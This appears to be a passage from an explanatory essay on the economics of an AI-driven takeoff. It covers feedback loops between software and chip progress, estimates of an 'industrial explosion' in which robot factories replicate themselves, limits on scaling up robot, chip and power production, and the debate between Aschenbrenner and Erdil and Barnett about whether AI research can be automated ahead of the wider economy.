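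Two feedback loops that would each die out alone can sustain each other. Suppose that one unit of progress in software leads to 0.7 units of further progress in software and 0.4 in chips, and that one unit in chips leads to 0.7 in chips and 0.4 in software. With software alone, each round of progress would be smaller than the last, falling from 1 unit to 0.7 and then 0.49. With both loops running, one unit in each leads to 1.1 units in each, then 1.21, so progress speeds up. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why an estimate for software alone can't rule out an explosion.

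*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by the same four researchers, reports their calculation that automating 13% of the tasks in every part of the economy would be enough for explosive growth. Automating a task in chip research would help about ten times as much as automating one in the production of final goods, because diminishing returns have been much weaker in chip research than elsewhere.

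Chips have become much harder to keep improving, as Thorstad's example shows, but the number of transistors on a chip still doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled only about four times. By the method used earlier for software, r is the first number of doublings divided by the second, or about 5, which is well above most estimates for software.

In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere, and output becomes infinite within six years. Like the other equations that reach infinity, the model must fail before then. Explosive growth can also start very slowly. Davidson and colleagues point out that an economy just past the threshold for explosive growth might take many decades to reach that point.

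The 13% figure is so low mainly because this version of the model leaves out weak links like those of Jones and Tonetti, so abundant AI labour can make up for scarce human labour. Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks matter, but growth can still be explosive if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

Binder (2026) calculates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that if people still have to do one task in 20, and everyone freed from the other 19 moves to that task, production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers. If AI then learns half of what remains, the limit rises to 40-fold. Each halving of the human share doubles the limit, so growth can continue as long as automation stays ahead of it. The calculation assumes that people can retrain for the remaining jobs, which would be hard if those jobs required rare skills. Chan and colleagues write that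 nobody has data on which research tasks will stay difficult to automate, or on how much those tasks would slow everything else.

### Robots that build robots

In 2025, Davidson and Hadshar described an *industrial explosion*, in which robots build factories, the factories build more robots, and physical output grows faster and faster. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide it into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then autonomous robots and factories copy themselves, and finally machines build things atom by atom, much as Drexler proposed.

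They consider the case for self-improvement stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason to agree is that a second robot factory can produce as much as the first if it gets the same materials, while a second team of researchers may just repeat the first team's work. An industrial explosion also requires only AI and robots that can do the work people do now, not superintelligence or new inventions.

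Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving estimated how quickly a system of industries could grow if it reinvested everything it made. Binder used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. For example, steelmakers buy ore and electricity, machine builders buy steel, and power stations buy machines. Binder also accounted for the equipment each industry uses and how fast it wears out. If $100 worth of machines can replace their own worn parts and also produce another $100 worth of machines in a year, the system doubles in a year.

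Today's economy grows far more slowly because new factories would have no workers. Americans therefore consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Robots would supply the missing labour and cost much less than human workers. A $30,000 robot working around the clock, in place of labour costing $30 an hour, would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. Only the early robots would pay for themselves this quickly, because wages for such work would fall once robots were common.

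*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the technical version of Binder's calculation, gives a continuously compounded growth rate of 0.56 a year if factories keep their present hours, which means doubling in about 15 months. Running machines day and night on emergency schedules cuts this to about 10 months. If factories keep their present hours but robots and computing cost ten times as much as expected, doubling takes just over two years.

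*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* allows for cheaper short-lived equipment and for the best production methods of any period since 1947, and arrives at four to eight months. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times that eventually fall to a week. Ten doublings make a 1,024-fold expansion, so these estimates imply very different futures:

| Time for each doubling | Time for a thousandfold expansion |
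|---|---|
| 20 months (Binder's estimate if half of output goes to consumption) | 17 years |
| 1 year | 10 years |
| 4 to 8 months | 3 to 7 years |
| 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 1 week | 10 weeks |

Only the last row would be sudden in the usual sense of days to months. The early doublings would also take longer than the later ones, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few of the machines that make machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the shift towards making more of these machines and uses energy production as the best single measure of the economy's size. If the economy reinvests half its output and new equipment takes six months to come into use, energy production doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. If the remaining eight doublings took 20 months each, the thousandfold expansion would take about 20 years.

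These models leave out new technology, which would probably speed growth greatly over 20 years. But they also assume that robots can already do every job and that investors put money where it brings the fastest growth. Natural resources would also limit growth. Binder calculates that cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and that replacing fossil fuels at today's costs would bring the doubling time closer to two years than one. The world now uses about 20 terawatts of power. Unless industry became much more efficient, a thousandfold expansion would require more than a tenth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

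### How quickly people could build the first robots

People have to build many robots before robots can build more robots. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. Robots don't yet drive this growth themselves, because people do nearly all the work of building them and most buyers want them for research or marketing. Production of robotic arms, which do useful work in factories, takes about eight years to double.

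Denain and Rivière then imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, making demand for them almost unlimited. Factories would be the first obstacle. Tesla's Shanghai car plant began trial production eight months after building work started, and manufacturers in China could probably do no better than six to nine months. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, though a company could convert an existing car plant in six to ten months.

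The scarcest parts would be high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. If every suitable reducer went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year. Makers could expand production, since reducers don't need the extreme precision of computer chips. Denain and Rivière conclude that production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck.

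Wartime production gives some support to these figures. American fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year after mobilisation. But even with huge government spending, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

Ten million robots working around the clock would put in about as many hours as 44 million people, or a little over 1% of the world's workforce. They could make a big difference if companies used them to build more robots and factories, but they couldn't replace human labour in general. Denain and Rivière's estimates assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion. Better planning by AI might save months, and robots that helped build factories would shorten the later rounds.

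### Chip plants, memory and power

Robots also need computing power, and chip plants are among the slowest factories to build. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started mass production there in late 2024. If an economy doubled every year and each chip plant took three years to build, companies would have to start building enough plants to meet eight times the economy's current needs.

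A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* argued that advanced chips could be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips make up only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so such an economy could afford to build extra capacity early. The commenter doubted that extra money could expand such a complicated industry that quickly. Another reader suggested that the problem might apply only to the most advanced chips, because older kinds are easier to make. Binder admitted that he hadn't studied chipmaking in detail and that the bottleneck might not show up in his tables because they group chipmaking into a larger industry.

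His answer also depends on how much computation an AI worker needs. If it needs as much as Carlsmith's best guess for the human brain, one server can replace about 130 workers, at a cost of $425,000 including the server's share of the data centre. If AI needed 1,000 times as much computation, each worker would need nearly eight servers, costing over $3 million. An automated economy would then spend most of its effort on chips until AI became more efficient, which would take about three years at recent rates of improvement.

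Data centres take much less time to build than chip plants. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI took 122 days to get 100,000 AI chips running in an empty factory in Memphis, Tennessee. The local grid couldn't yet supply enough electricity, so xAI brought in gas turbines. Environmental groups objected that it had no permits for them. Power is also the slowest important industry to expand in Binder's model, because electricity generation is already large and requires a lot of equipment.

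So far, computing power for AI has grown faster than any of these industries. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. Part of that growth came from giving AI a larger share of existing chip production, and in 2026 AI's demand for memory chips helped cause a shortage. That share can't keep rising for long. If AI already used half of all memory chips, using the rest would allow only one more doubling. Further growth would require new plants or better chips.

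Governments could slow all this by refusing permits. Binder thinks refusals would only delay it, because an automated economy could grow almost anywhere and some country would want the profits. This argument is more convincing for robots than for advanced chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, so a few governments could hold back the whole industry.

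### Does software have to wait for the physical economy?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI only has to automate AI research to set off an intelligence explosion. He thought millions of automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress, or a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency, into a year or less. In his view, robots could come later, because a superintelligence would be able to solve the remaining robotics problems.

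Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett took nearly the opposite view in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), which Epoch AI published shortly before they helped found the company Mechanize. They argued that research involves so many kinds of work that an AI able to do all of it could also do most other jobs. They therefore expected AI to transform the wider economy before it fully automated research. Most of the growth would come from adding AI workers and equipment throughout the economy, and that growth would also pay for the chips that further AI progress needs.

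Events up to December 2026 fit Aschenbrenner's order better. AI already does a substantial share of the research at Anthropic, while humanoid robots do hardly any productive work. AI research turned out to be easier to automate than many ordinary jobs, partly because it happens on computers and often has clear measures of success.

Erdil and Barnett may still be right about what ultimately limits progress. AI companies have added chips every year while their software improved, so nobody has seen how far software can advance with a fixed number of chips. If experiments need ever more compute, the software loop will slow to the pace at which chip plants and power stations are built, and the takeoff will last years. If AI researchers can learn enough from small experiments, AI could far surpass human ability while the world still has fewer than a million humanoid robots.

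Even then, factories would need years to catch up, but some dangers don't depend on them. Chan and colleagues give the example of an AI that speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus copies itself and spreads without help, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to patients one at a time.
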